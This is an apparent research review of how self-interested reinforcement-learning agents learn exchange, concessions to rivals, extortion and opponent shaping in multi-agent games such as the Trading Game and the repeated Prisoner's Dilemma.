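Agents also earn reward for collecting newly grown food. Food that another agent has put down doesn't count, since otherwise agents could collect unlimited reward by putting down and picking up the same fruit.

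Days and nights last 24 steps each. At the darkest point of the night, an agent incurs a penalty of 10 per step unless it is near a campfire in the middle of the map, where a three-by-three area is completely safe. An agent has time to empty one patch during the day, but must stay out for part of the night to collect both foods. The penalty therefore encourages each agent to collect one food and spend the night close to agents carrying the other.

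Half a unit of food lasts five steps. An agent that receives half a unit of the food it lacks earns 1 per step instead of 0.1, a gain of 4.5. An agent that gives away half a unit of its own food runs out five steps sooner, a loss of 0.5. A swap therefore gains each agent about 4. Garbus and Pollack give a rougher estimate of 4.5. But an agent that takes its partner's food and gives nothing gains 4.5, so this too is a Prisoner's Dilemma if the agents meet only once.

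Each agent had its own neural network, with a memory of earlier steps, and trained on its own rewards using PPO. It could see nearby agents and what they were carrying. Within about 10,000 training iterations, the agents had learned to gather food by day and return to the fire at night. For roughly 45,000 more iterations, they waited out the nights without trading, and each ate only what it had collected.

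The agents learned to exchange food at around 55,000 iterations. PPO agents choose their actions partly at random during training, so they had always dropped a little food by accident, and a neighbour sometimes picked it up. Over three nights, the group at first exchanged only half a unit in total, but thousands of iterations later the volume settled at about nine units of fruit and nine of greens.

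The trained pairs swapped about 1.5 units of each food per night, which is close to the practical limit. Two agents with five units each could ideally swap 2.5 units of each food, but they eat some of it on the way back to the fire.

### Drop, then change places

In four of the five runs, the agents formed two pairs that traded every night. (In the fifth, one agent also learned to leave food for a third agent that could disrupt its trading.) The pairs used a routine that Garbus and Pollack call "drop-swap":

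1. An agent carrying fruits and an agent carrying greens stand on neighbouring squares.
2. Each puts down half a unit of its own food.
3. Each moves to the other's square.
4. Each picks up the food it finds there.
5. They return to their original squares and start again.

The agents could have traded with less effort by standing on the same square, putting down their food and picking up each other's. But then a cheat could take the other agent's food with a single action. When the agents stand on neighbouring squares, a cheat has to move before it can pick up the food. Agents act one after another, so the owner, still standing on its food, can take it back with one action after the cheat moves.

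Frean and Marsland (2022) concluded in *Holds enable one-shot reciprocal exchange* that strangers can swap goods safely without a third party only if they have at least a shared hold, either on an object or on the other party. In most exchanges between people, though, it is enough for each side to believe it could get such a hold if the other seemed about to cheat. An agent standing on the food it has put down is in a similar position, because it can take the food back if its partner offers nothing.

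### What happened when researchers cheated

To test whether the routine protected agents from cheating, Garbus and Pollack overrode the actions of trained agents to make them cheat their partners in two ways. In one, the controlled agent put down food, waited for its partner to do the same, and then took its own food back before going for the partner's. In the other, it put down nothing and tried to take the food its partner had offered.

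The researchers made every agent in the four paired runs try both. The partner withdrew its offer every time, returning to its original square if necessary, so the researchers never got an agent's food without giving something in return.

This is good evidence of exchange in the strict sense, because leaving the food depended on getting something back. The amount of food that changed hands would not have shown this, since agents that gave food away unconditionally could have transferred just as much.

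Garbus and Pollack found such a consistent defence surprising because a cheated agent loses only 0.5, and the loss comes later, when its food runs out early. They attribute the defence to the effect that withdrawing an offer has on what the partner learns. If an agent gave food away unconditionally, its partner would have no reason to offer anything. By giving only in return for food, an agent makes offering food more rewarding for its partner than keeping it. This has the same effect as tit for tat, although the agents don't plan to influence each other's learning.

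The pairs were much less successful against outsiders. Garbus and Pollack made agents from one pair interfere with another, and intercepted food from seven of the eight pairs at least once. Some pairs ignored the outsider, while others refused to start trading when it stood next to them. A few lost food in their first exchange and then refused to trade again that night or later. Some pairs guarded against one outsider and ignored the other.

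Garbus and Pollack suggest that this depends on when each pair discovered exchange. If one pair learns to trade long before the other, the two remaining agents have good reason to practise stealing, and the traders to practise defence. If both pairs discover trade at about the same time, stealing soon becomes less rewarding than trading with a partner, so neither pair gets much practice at stealing or defence. The researchers had no precise measure of defence to test this idea with.

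### One partner and one price

The researchers also kept each agent's usual partner away from the campfire and paired the agent with a member of the other pair that carried the food it needed. Usual partners exchanged about 4.5 units of each food over three nights. Many of the new pairs exchanged nothing, others exchanged only half a unit, and some exchanged nearly as much as usual partners.

All four agents had spent thousands of nights around the same small fire, so the new partners were already familiar. Yet most agents had learned a bargain with one particular partner, and only some could apply it to another. If fruits and greens had a general market value for these agents, they should have accepted any partner with the right food.

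The price also behaved unlike an ordinary market price. In two further sets of runs, Garbus and Pollack put six units in each patch of one food and four in each patch of the other. Early in training, agents with the plentiful food often gave some away. An agent eats 4.8 units over a full day and night, so one with six units can drop 1.2 without loss.

These free gifts may have helped exchange to develop. Agents with the scarcer food began to offer some in return, which gave their partners a reason to drop more than the occasional surplus. The exchange rate then settled close to one for one, although one food was 50% more common than the other. In Fruit Market, by contrast, agents changed their exchange rates when one fruit became more common.

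Garbus and Pollack do not explain this result. Part of the reason may be that a better price is hard to learn. Ignoring food eaten on the way, an agent with four units of greens can swap two for two fruits and eat both foods together for 20 steps. At a price of three fruits for two greens, it could give up only 1.6 units of greens and eat both for 24 steps. To get that price, it would have to refuse to trade until its partner put down extra food, and risk losing a trade worth far more than the improvement. In Fruit Market, by contrast, an agent could ask for a different price with a single action.

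### Why the campfire matters

Garbus and Pollack repeated the experiment with weaker night penalties, using five runs for each setting. With a maximum penalty of 3 per step instead of 10, the agents stayed out after dark to collect both foods themselves. They traded less and earned less in total than the agents facing the higher penalty. They also lost more to night penalties, because they spent much longer outside the campfire area.

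With no night penalty, agents passed food to each other slightly more often than with a penalty of 3, but hardly ever got anything in return. Most of these transfers were of surplus food that the giver would never have eaten. Nearby agents with different foods often didn't swap them. Reciprocal exchange did not develop within ten days of computing time.

The researchers conclude that to learn to exchange food, agents need long periods together with little else to do. This would also explain why Fruit Market agents never learned to trade by dropping fruit. They roamed a larger map, and each episode included ten of the sixteen agents, chosen at random, so two agents could rarely repeat the same exchange many times.

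The experiment doesn't fully separate this explanation from a simpler one, that agents exchange food when they have more need of a partner. The night penalty brings agents together, but it also makes collecting both foods alone much less rewarding. Researchers could separate the two explanations by putting a barrier between the fruits and the greens, so that no agent could collect both, and then varying only how long the agents spend together.

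The games also differ in how quickly agents can eat, which may be just as important. In Fruit Market, an agent can eat its fruit as soon as it picks it, while the Trading Game makes agents eat slowly, so they arrive at the fire with food left over. This avoids one of the problems that Johanson and colleagues identified, that agents had nothing to trade because they had already eaten it.

The size of the possible gain is a less likely explanation. A Fruit Market player gives up 1 for a possible 8, while a Trading Game agent gives up 0.5 for a possible 4.5. Lack of training probably isn't the explanation either. If each Trading Game iteration used one batch of 2,000 steps, agents discovered exchange after about 110 million steps, while the standard Fruit Market experiments gave each agent about 800 million.

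Exchange in the Trading Game also requires the right amount of food. If there is too little, agents eat it before they can trade. If there is too much, they have leftovers and can collect the other food the next day instead of trading for it. An experimenter who tested only too little or too much food might wrongly conclude that the agents were incapable of exchange.

### When the return comes late

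In a drop-swap exchange, each agent can see the other's offer and gets it within a few steps. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards (2025) studied a case in which the gift is invisible and the return comes later. They named their Manitokan task after a practice of Indigenous nations on the North American plains, who left goods at effigies for others to use.

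Two agents each have a locked door, but there is only one key. An agent earns a small reward for opening its own door. If both doors are open, each agent gets a larger reward and the episode ends. To earn the larger reward, the first agent to find the key has to open its door and then put the key down where the other can find it. Each agent sees only the squares immediately around it, so an agent that finds the key can't tell whether the other has already used it.

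An agent gains nothing by keeping the key after it has opened its door. Even so, agents trained with a wide range of standard algorithms earned the joint reward less often than agents acting at random. With most of the algorithms designed for teams, the agents almost stopped dropping the key. Telling the agents whether their door was open and whether they were holding the key didn't solve the problem.

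The agents struggled with credit assignment, which means working out which earlier action led to a reward. An agent that drops the key is rewarded only after its partner has found the key, carried it to the other door and opened it. If the partner hasn't yet learned to do this, dropping the key brings no reward, and the first agent may learn to stop dropping it before its partner improves.

Malenfant and Richards then added each agent's previous action to its observations. With this change, agents using a simple policy-gradient method, which directly makes rewarded actions more likely, did much better than random. The agents already had a memory, but now it could include having dropped the key. Results still varied widely, and agents trained with PPO still failed.

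The researchers made success more consistent by adding a correction to the learning rule. The correction accounts for how the joint reward depends on a partner whose policy keeps changing. The steadiest version needs only the agent's own policy, but the designer must specify which part of the reward is individual and which is shared.

PPO agents learned to exchange food in the Trading Game even though giving involved a small loss, but they didn't learn to pass on the key in the Manitokan task, where giving involved no loss. A quick and visible return may therefore matter more for learning to give than keeping the loss small. The comparison is only suggestive, because the PPO agents in the Manitokan task trained for at most 48 million steps, and by the estimate above, the agents in the Trading Game hadn't started trading by then.

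### Turning theft into trade

People can often reach a bargain even when nothing protects what they own. Bar-Gill and Engel (2016), in *Bargaining in the Absence of Property Rights*, found in experiments that efficient trades were just as likely when one person could take the asset from another.

In *Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property*, Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson (2010) studied people who could specialise, trade with one another and steal at no cost. Some groups came to respect property without outside enforcement when their members organised themselves, understood the gains from trade, and convinced one another that avoiding theft would benefit everyone. Giving people optional ways to protect their goods tended to worsen the results.

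*Learning to respect property by refashioning theft into trade* (Kimbrough, 2010) compared people with programmed agents. The agents returned favours and adjusted their behaviour by hill climbing, making small changes and keeping those that worked. Kimbrough set them up to match human behaviour when property was protected, then used them to predict what people would do when anyone could take anything.

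The prediction failed because people in five of the six sessions developed a convention that the agents had not. Under this convention, called "mutual taking", taking from each other became a form of trade and largely replaced theft. When Kimbrough made the convention available to the programmed agents, they adopted it, and their behaviour matched the human results again.

Those agents could already reciprocate, so they had lacked only the convention. The neural networks in the Trading Game eventually developed a similar convention from ordinary movements, with each side taking what the other had left on the ground. Fruit Market agents could have done the same with their drop action, but they abandoned it long before learning what it could be used for.

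## Do agents learn to buy off a rival who can interfere?

In the Trading Game, agents trade fruits and greens by leaving food on the ground, and a third agent can spoil a trade by getting in the way or taking the food. In most runs, all four agents had trading partners and little reason to interfere with others. Garbus and Pollack describe one run in which an agent had no partner, and another agent learned to leave it some food before trading with someone else. This is the clearest reported case of a learning agent making a concession to a rival.

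### One agent without a partner

The usual pairs form when each agent empties its own patch. In this run, the agents, named here after their colours in the researchers' pictures, divided the four patches unevenly. Purple visited both patches at the top of the map, one of fruits and one of greens, and accepted a small penalty for staying out into the evening. Blue and Orange split the other fruit patch, and Pink had the other greens patch to itself. Purple had both foods and little need to trade, which left Blue and Orange with fruits and only Pink with greens.

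At the campfire, the other three agents behaved as follows:

1. Pink put down some of its greens and moved towards Blue.
2. Orange left Blue and headed for the greens.
3. Pink and Blue began to swap food.
4. Orange picked up the greens while Pink and Blue finished their exchange.

In an ordinary exchange, an agent takes its food back if its partner offers nothing. Here Pink walked away without waiting for anything in return, and Orange could collect the greens when Pink was already three squares away. This happened in every evaluation of the fully trained agents, so it was a stable habit in this group.

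### What happened without the offering

The researchers tested whether the greens affected Orange's behaviour by taking control of Pink and stopping it from dropping them. They also had to steer Pink through the exchange with Blue, because Pink never tried to trade until it had left something for Orange.

This time, Orange stayed and occupied a square that the pair could have used. Pink went around it and began an exchange with Blue. But when Blue put down some fruit, Orange stepped onto the square with the fruit, where it could pick it up before Pink arrived. The researchers, playing as Pink, took back the greens they had offered. Orange then moved away, and Garbus and Pollack suggest it may have done so to tempt the other two into trying again.

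This is good evidence that the offering kept Orange from interfering, but weaker evidence that Pink had learned to drop greens for that reason. In other runs, agents with more food than they could eat sometimes dropped it for nothing, and Pink had a whole patch while Blue and Orange had half a patch each. Pink would not trade until it had left an offering, which suggests that the offering was connected with the exchange, but Pink may have learned the two actions in a fixed order. The researchers could have tested this by keeping Orange away from the campfire, as they did with trading partners in another experiment. If Pink had still dropped the greens even without Orange there, this would have been a poor example of buying off a rival.

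A person also made Pink's decisions during the test, including withdrawing the offer. A trained agent with practice at avoiding Orange might have completed the trade. Garbus and Pollack illustrate one attempt by Orange to block an exchange but don't report how often Orange succeeded.

### How common was it?

Concessions developed in four of 15 runs (27%). These were one of the five standard runs and, in the experiments with unequal supplies of fruits and greens, one of five runs in one group and two of five in the other. If every run had the same chance of producing a concession, the 95% confidence interval for that chance would be 8% to 55%.

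The researchers describe and test only the concession in the standard run. They left the other three runs out of their analysis of exchange rates because the concessions distorted the ratio of fruits to greens. They don't say which agent made the concession in those runs, or whether its rival interfered when it didn't. A pair needed up to four days of computing to start trading reliably, which helps explain why there were so few runs.

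### Was the payment worthwhile?

Garbus and Pollack do not calculate a break-even point, but their reward figures are enough for a rough one. Giving away half a unit of greens loses Pink at most 0.5 in reward, because it would have eaten those greens on their own, and the researchers put the gain from a completed exchange at about 4.5. If paying Orange raises the chance of completing an exchange by q, Pink should pay when:

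q × 4.5 > 0.5, which is the same as q > 1/9

The payment is therefore worthwhile if it saves an exchange more than about one time in nine. The table shows how this changes under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Loss from paying | Gain from trade | Payment must save the trade more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' estimate | 0.5 | 4.5 | 1 time in 9 |
| Gain recalculated from the game's rules | 0.5 | 4.0 | 1 time in 8 |
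| As above, but one payment protects two exchanges | 0.5 | 8.0 | 1 time in 16 |
| Pink would never have eaten the greens | 0 | 4.5 | 0 times |

Nobody has measured q. If Orange always blocked an unpaid exchange, as it did in the attempt the researchers illustrate, q would be 1 and the payment would bring in eight or nine times what Pink gave up.

The same figures may explain why Pink gave Orange food and Blue did not, although both benefited from an undisturbed exchange. Orange already had fruits, so another half-unit from Blue would have been worth at most 0.5 to Orange. Half a unit of greens was worth 4.5 because Orange could eat it with its fruits.

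Giving those greens away may not have been Pink's best option, however. Orange had fruits to trade, and Pink could have gained about 4 by swapping the greens with Orange instead. Pink may have settled on a policy that was better than being blocked but worse than trading with both agents. Garbus and Pollack explain the uneven division of the patches in a similar way, as a poor arrangement that learning agents can get stuck in.

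### Is it tolerated theft?

Garbus and Pollack consider tolerated theft the closest match among theories of food sharing. In their comparison, the missed chance to trade takes the place of the losses from defending food.

The theory allows for a peaceful transfer, as in Jaeggi and Gurven's peccary example, if the food is worth much less to the owner than to the newcomer. Pink's greens meet that condition because they are worth nine times as much to Orange as to Pink. The usual explanation for such a difference is that the owner is nearly full, but here it arises because the two foods are worth more together.

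The label also fits less well because agents in this game can't take food that another agent is carrying. Pink could have kept all its greens without defending them, and Orange's presence put only the exchange with Blue at risk. Pink used one resource to protect its access to another, while a chimpanzee that tolerates theft gives up part of the meat its rival is trying to get.

Pink also put the greens down before Orange tried to take anything. *Experimental Tests of the Tolerated Theft and Risk-Reduction Theories of Resource Exchange* (2018), an experiment with people, treats tolerated theft as taking and reciprocity as giving. Pink's behaviour would count as giving, although all Orange did in return was stay away. *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species* distinguishes giving food unprompted from giving it in response to begging and from tolerated theft.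 Someone who saw only the greens on the ground might take them for a spontaneous gift, because the pressure from Orange became obvious only when the researchers withheld the greens.

### Sharing under pressure

Research on begging offers a closer match. *The Selfish Nature of Generosity* (Stevens, 2004) describes the primatologist Richard Wrangham's 1975 proposal that, because defending food takes energy and time, owners may give beggars part of it to be left alone. *Food sharing* (Stevens and Stephens, 2002) turned this into a formal model, which predicts that owners may benefit from sharing if they eat slowly compared with the rate at which harassment harms them. It also predicts that beggars should harass only if they get something from it besides the food that owners share, such as dropped scraps.

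Orange appears to meet this last condition. In the researchers' test, it was about to get Blue's fruit by disrupting the exchange, so harassment could have been rewarding before Pink paid to avoid it.

Stevens tested the idea on 12 chimpanzees and 12 squirrel monkeys, all adult females, paired within species. One animal in each pair received food, with or without a mesh partition between the two. The food was either solid or partly cut so that it would fall apart as the owner ate, leaving scraps for the beggar.

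Without the partition, beggars of both species harassed more and owners shared more. Easier access to the food may explain some of the increase in sharing, because Stevens counted food that a beggar peacefully collected within the owner's reach as shared. But even among the trials without a partition, owners shared more often when beggars harassed them, and gave up a larger proportion of the food when harassment lasted longer. Cutting the food increased harassment by chimpanzees but not by squirrel monkeys, and did not affect sharing in either species.

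Squirrel monkeys rarely share food in the wild, yet they shared as often as the chimpanzees in this experiment. Stevens argues that sharing under harassment doesn't require a lasting relationship or a record of past favours, because the owner benefits as soon as the harassment stops. That immediate benefit makes such sharing plausible for independent learners, which struggle to connect a gift with a much later reward. Pink, for example, could trade within a few steps of buying off its rival.

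Stevens also separates harassment from punishment by timing. A harasser imposes a loss while the owner is refusing to share, and a punisher does so afterwards. Garbus and Pollack call interference with an exchange an indirect form of punishment, but by Stevens's definition it is harassment, because Orange interferes while Pink is withholding greens.

Even in animals, researchers often infer the harm done by begging from owners' responses to it. *Effects of food type and abundance on begging and sharing*, a study of captive Asian small-clawed otters, found that owners shared when others begged, whether actively or passively. It concluded that begging did owners enough harm to make them share, but recommended that future work measure the losses from begging and sharing. Such measurements should be easier in the Trading Game, where researchers could run thousands of nights with Orange present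 or absent, with and without a payment, and compare Pink's total reward.

### Bribery or extortion?

Calling the greens a bribe emphasises that Pink lets Orange have them so that Orange will stay away. The term "extortion" adds the claim that Orange interferes in order to get them. Both terms describe the same sequence of moves, but they differ on what keeps the interference going.

Orange might stand near Pink and Blue because it sometimes gets food that way, or to get Pink's greens for a trade of its own. In either case, the greens Pink leaves draw Orange away from something it already had a reason to do. Alternatively, Orange might gain nothing directly from blocking an exchange and have learned to do it only because Pink responds by leaving greens. Continuing the training with Pink unable to leave greens for Orange would help separate these explanations. If Orange gradually stopped interfering,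 the greens had probably been maintaining the behaviour.

Other learning agents have clearly developed extortion. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) trained agents to take account of how their actions would change an opponent's learning. Against opponents that learned in the ordinary way, these agents found policies that pushed the opponent into cooperating on unfair terms. Over 64 random starts, the policies closely resembled a known family of extortion strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Such a strategy ties the two players' rewards together:

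extorter's reward − P = χ × (victim's reward − P)

P is the payoff when both players defect, and χ is a number greater than 1. If P is 1 and χ is 3, a victim that raises its own reward to 1.5 raises the extorter's to 2.5. The victim still gains by cooperating, so it has no selfish reason to stop.

Orange did not have a learning method of this kind, but an agent may not need one to learn extortion. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), an agent first learned to adapt to different opponents during an episode. A new agent then trained against a fixed copy of the first and learned to extort it. Agents in the Trading Game can also adapt within an episode, since some refused to trade again that night after an outsider took their food. Orange may therefore have learned to extort greens from Pink, although the published test can't establish this.

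The terms of the bargain also differ from those of a typical extortion strategy. Orange gains 4.5 from half a unit of greens, but Pink gains about 4 from each exchange and may complete several. Nobody has shown that Orange gets a larger share of the benefit than Pink.

### Payments in other settings

No replication of the concession run appears to have been published by December 2026, and there seems to be no other report of independent learners handing over physical food to stop a rival from disrupting a trade. In the closest comparisons, agents either make no such concession or don't learn to make it. In *In Trust We Survive*, self-interested agents learn to avoid damaging clashes over food, but they don't give their rivals anything. Malenfant and Richards note that in earlier research on "gifting", agents can transfer part of their reward to one another, rather than an object the recipient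 needs for its task.

*Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024) analyses payments of money. Each human user decides how much their agent will pay other agents for each possible outcome, and the agents then play the same game many times. The agents are "no-regret" learners, meaning that over a long period they do at least about as well as any single fixed action would have done.

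In the first example, two agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma both learn to defect and earn 1/3 each. The first user then has their agent pay slightly more than 1/3 whenever the other agent cooperates. The second agent learns to cooperate, while the first continues to defect. After the payment, the first user earns just under 5/3 and the second just over 1/3, so both are better off, but the first gets nearly all the gain.

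This supports the idea that a selfish agent can benefit from paying a rival to change its behaviour. Kolumbus and colleagues also prove that in two-player games, such payments leave neither user worse off. With more players, someone outside the bargain may lose. In their model of second-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, payments between bidders can leave the seller with almost no revenue. In the Trading Game, however, Blue benefited from a bargain between the other two agents, because Pink's payment to Orange also protected Blue's side of the exchange.

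Their agents, however, do not have to discover payment for themselves, and the amount depends on what the recipient has just done. Pink, by contrast, leaves its greens in advance and cannot make Orange stay away after collecting them. Orange may stay away because fetching the greens takes it out of position for long enough, or because it has learned that interfering again would bring it less reward. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by putting Orange back beside the pair as soon as it picks up the greens.

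## Does looking further ahead make self-interested agents yield?

A high discount factor could encourage agents either to yield or to fight, because both can mean giving something up now for a benefit a few steps later. One agent might leave food for a rival so that it can trade in peace, while another might stop eating to chase its rival away. Either act is worthwhile only if later rewards count for enough. In Gathering, a high discount factor made agents more aggressive, but Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* that it can also make cooperation stable.

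### One rule for attacking and cooperating

In one model, Geng and colleagues had two agents repeatedly play a donation game. A cooperator gives up c so that the other agent receives a larger amount, b, while a defector gives nothing. Each agent sees what both did in the previous round and learns from its own rewards by Q-learning. Geng and colleagues proved that a pair of policies is stable under this kind of learning if, in every situation, the action each policy prescribes brings more discounted reward than the alternative.

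Two cooperative policies can meet this condition. Grim trigger cooperates until the other agent defects, then defects for good. Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates after any round in which both agents did the same thing and defects after any round in which they differed. The conditions are:

grim trigger: γ > c/b

win-stay, lose-shift: γ > c/(b − c)

With b at 5 and c at 1, the thresholds are 0.2 and 0.25. Grim trigger is fragile in practice, because a single exploratory defection ends cooperation permanently. In simulations with γ at 0.999, the agents learned win-stay, lose-shift.

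The same reasoning works for any Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4. Against grim trigger, an agent that always cooperates gets 3 in every round. An agent that defects gets 4 once and 1 in every later round. Cooperating is better if:

3/(1 − γ) > 4 + γ/(1 − γ), which simplifies to γ > 1/3

At γ = 0.5, cooperating is worth 6 and defecting 5, but at γ = 0.2, cooperating is worth 3.75 and defecting 4.25. Win-stay, lose-shift punishes a defection for only one round, so the agent compares 3 + 3γ with 4 + γ. The threshold for cooperating rises to γ = 1/2 because a milder punishment works only on more patient agents.

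More generally, an agent that gives up x now to gain g in every later step comes out ahead if γ > x/(x + g). In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, x is 1 and g is 2. The same rule applies to an attack. Suppose an agent in Gathering loses half an apple by spending one step aiming, then collects an extra half-apple per step because its rival never returns. Both x and g are 0.5, so the attack is worthwhile if γ is above 1/2.

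A higher discount factor therefore favours the act with the delayed benefit, which is removing a rival in Gathering and keeping a partner in the donation game. The agents that Geng and colleagues studied could not remove each other, so their result doesn't show that patient agents would still cooperate if removal were possible.

In Wolfpack, a higher discount factor led to more lone hunting. This result is harder to explain this way, because a wolf that waits for its partner delays its reward to get a larger one, so patience ought to encourage joint hunting.

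Patience can also favour restraint when agents have no information about each other. Geng and colleagues gave the donation game a productive state, in which cooperation provides a benefit of 5, and a degraded state, in which it provides only 2. Any defection leads to the degraded state in the next round, and only mutual cooperation restores the productive one. Each agent sees the state but not who caused it. Cooperating in both states is stable if γ exceeds c divided by the difference between the two benefits, which is 1/3 when c is 1.

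This is closer to the commons game of Perolat and colleagues, but the agents in that game used up the map's resources before they learned to drive one another away, even with a discount factor of 0.99. They harvested in a group of 12, and each agent's restraint made little difference to the total.

### Why learners miss a cooperative equilibrium

A stable policy is one that agents will keep if they reach it, but they may never reach it. Mutual defection is also stable in these repeated games, because an agent facing a constant defector only loses by cooperating.

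Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, trained pairs of independent learners on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent got −1 per round if both cooperated and −2 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 0 and the other agent got −3. With these payoffs, self-interested agents can sustain cooperation through a grim-trigger strategy when the discount factor γ is at least 1/2, and the researchers set it at 0.96. Yet over 50 runs, the learners averaged −1.98 per round, almost exactly the payoff for constant mutual defection.

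The likely reason is that each agent learns to defect early in training, before the other has learned to reward cooperation or punish defection. An untrained agent acts roughly at random, whatever its opponent has just done. Against an opponent that cooperates half the time, cooperating earns −2 on average and defecting earns −1.

Geng and colleagues found that agents that started as defectors still learned to cooperate, which they attribute to random variation in the experience agents learn from. An agent that updates its estimates from a small batch of rounds will sometimes see an unusual run in which cooperating did well. In a Stag Hunt, the expected time to escape defection grew exponentially with batch size.

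Batch size may partly explain why the two studies reached different results. Geng and colleagues used batches of 64 in their main simulations. Foerster and colleagues used either exact calculations, which contain no random variation, or batches of 4,000 episodes. The learning algorithms also differed, so a proper test would vary only the batch size.

Tit for tat surprisingly fails in the analysis by Geng and colleagues. When γ is above c/b, an agent facing tit for tat does best to cooperate every time, even after a defection, because retaliating would provoke more retaliation. Learning therefore turns one of the two agents into an unconditional cooperator, which the other can then exploit.

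### Influencing how a rival learns

An independent learner adjusts to its rival's current policy and ignores how its own behaviour affects what the rival learns next. Opponent shaping takes that effect into account. If Red punishes Blue for taking Red's food and rewards Blue for leaving it, Blue will learn to leave the food more often.

Foerster and colleagues introduced the first method of this kind for deep reinforcement learning, called LOLA. Let θ₁ stand for the adjustable numbers in the agent's policy and θ₂ for those in its rival's. V₁ and V₂ are their expected returns, and δ and η are step sizes. The symbol ∇₁ means the slope with respect to θ₁, and ∇₂ the slope with respect to θ₂. An independent learner uses only the first term in the brackets:

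change in θ₁ = δ × [∇₁V₁ + η (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂]

The second term multiplies how much the agent would gain from a change in its rival's policy by how far the agent can push the rival's next learning step in that direction.

A small example shows how this can reverse a decision. Suppose Red's policy is a single number x, its readiness to repay concessions, and Blue's is a number y, its readiness to make them. Raising x by one unit directly lowers Red's return by 1. Raising y by one unit raises Red's return by 3 and changes Blue's by 2x − 1, so Blue gains more by conceding when Red repays more. With η at 0.5, the first term is −1 and the second is 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 3. An independent learner would reduce x, while a LOLA agent would increase it.

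In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two LOLA agents averaged a reward of −1.06, close to the −1 they would get by always cooperating. They learned policies consistent with tit for tat in 81% of cases, compared with 21% for independent learners. When a LOLA agent played an independent learner, the LOLA agent got −1.28 and the independent learner got −1.54. Both did better than two independent learners playing each other, but the LOLA agent, which shapes the other's learning, gained more.

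### Leaving the other player's coins

Foerster and colleagues also tested LOLA in Coins, a grid game in which a red agent and a blue agent compete for red and blue coins that appear one at a time. An agent earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. An agent yields by leaving such a coin, giving up 1 point to spare the other agent a loss of 2.

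If both agents take every coin they can reach, half of those coins belong to the other player, and the gains and losses average out to zero. If each takes only its own colour, they earn 1 between them for every coin. Independent learners picked up coins regardless of colour, whereas about 80% of the coins LOLA agents collected were their own colour.

LOLA agents achieved this with direct access to the parameters of each other's neural networks, which a real rival would be unlikely to share. When they had to estimate the rival's policy from its actions, the proportion fell to about 60%, not far above the 50% expected from indiscriminate collecting.

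LOLA also assumes the rival is an independent learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) describes such agents as "arrogant", because each assumes it can shape the other without adapting in return. As a result, LOLA can push agents away from a stable solution they have reached.

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) reduced shaping to a simpler rule. An action's advantage is how much more return it brings than the agent expects on average in that situation. If the interaction has gone well for the agent so far, the rule makes it more likely to choose actions with a high advantage for the other player. If the interaction has gone badly, the rule makes those actions less likely.

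In the open version of Commons Harvest, five copies of the trained shaping agent shared the map with two agents that exploited them. On a scale where random play scores 0 and an agent trained to exploit others scores 1, the copies averaged 1.63 each, compared with 0.94 for the best existing methods. The copies also kept more of the apple bushes alive. However, their score comes from the best of ten training runs, so a typical run may do worse.

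### Who yields to whom?

A method that makes a rival cooperate needn't make the agent itself cooperate. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, show this with a method called DUOS. They trained a second neural network to produce the agent's learning rule instead of designing the rule by hand. At each stage, this network receives only the agent's own payoffs and experience, and outputs changes to the agent's policy. They trained it to maximise the agent's reward over a long series of matches in which the opponent may also be learning.

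In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, an independent learner facing DUOS ended up cooperating in 92.9% of rounds, while DUOS cooperated in 16.4%. At those rates, the independent learner earns about 0.6 per round, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation. When the researchers replayed the matches with DUOS using its final policy from the start, the independent learner cooperated in 14.1% of rounds. Its concessions were therefore a response to DUOS's continual policy changes.

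Two copies of DUOS reached 99.8% mutual cooperation by the end. This is weaker evidence of self-interested cooperation than it appears, because training credited each copy with the pair's average reward, so a copy gained from exploiting the other only if their total reward also rose.

Lee and colleagues compared DUOS with earlier methods in five games, scaling the scores so that the best method in each game got 1 and the worst got 0. DUOS had the highest average score, 0.815. Shaper, which *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) introduced for longer and more complex games, came second with 0.713. An independent learner averaged 0.391. The researchers left out Advantage Alignment because their checks did not confirm that they had reproduced its published results.

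Shaping worked less well in the two games closest to a contest over resources. In Chicken, Shaper and another shaping method had learned never to swerve. DUOS, using a rule it had learned in the Prisoner's Dilemma, didn't yield either, so the players mostly crashed. In Coins, DUOS came third of five. The rule it learned there was almost identical to ordinary reinforcement learning, so it wasn't shaping its opponent.

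Agents can also learn to cooperate from their own rewards, without a special mechanism for shaping. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, agents trained on 100-round episodes of the Prisoner's Dilemma, half with another learner and half with opponents using randomly chosen fixed strategies. The agents learned to cooperate with each other under two algorithms, one of them a standard method.

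The varied opponents were essential, since agents that trained only with another learner ended up defecting. To do well against varied opponents, an agent had to work out during an episode what its opponent was like and adjust to it. An agent that adjusts like this is open to extortion, and when two such agents try to extort each other, both become more cooperative.

Agents that received a description of each opponent at the start of the episode did the same. Because they didn't have to adapt to the opponent's actions, they lacked the weakness that would have led to mutual pressure.

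### Building reciprocity into the agent

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) took a more direct approach in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*. Their agent learns to predict how its rival will respond to each of its actions. It then uses its own value estimates to evaluate the situation from both its own position and its rival's. In its cooperative mode, it adds the two values.

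The table applies this to the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, and weights both values equally. The first number in each sum is the agent's own payoff.

| Predicted action of the rival | Agent cooperates | Agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 + 3 = 6 | 4 + 0 = 4 |
| **Defect** | 0 + 4 = 4 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

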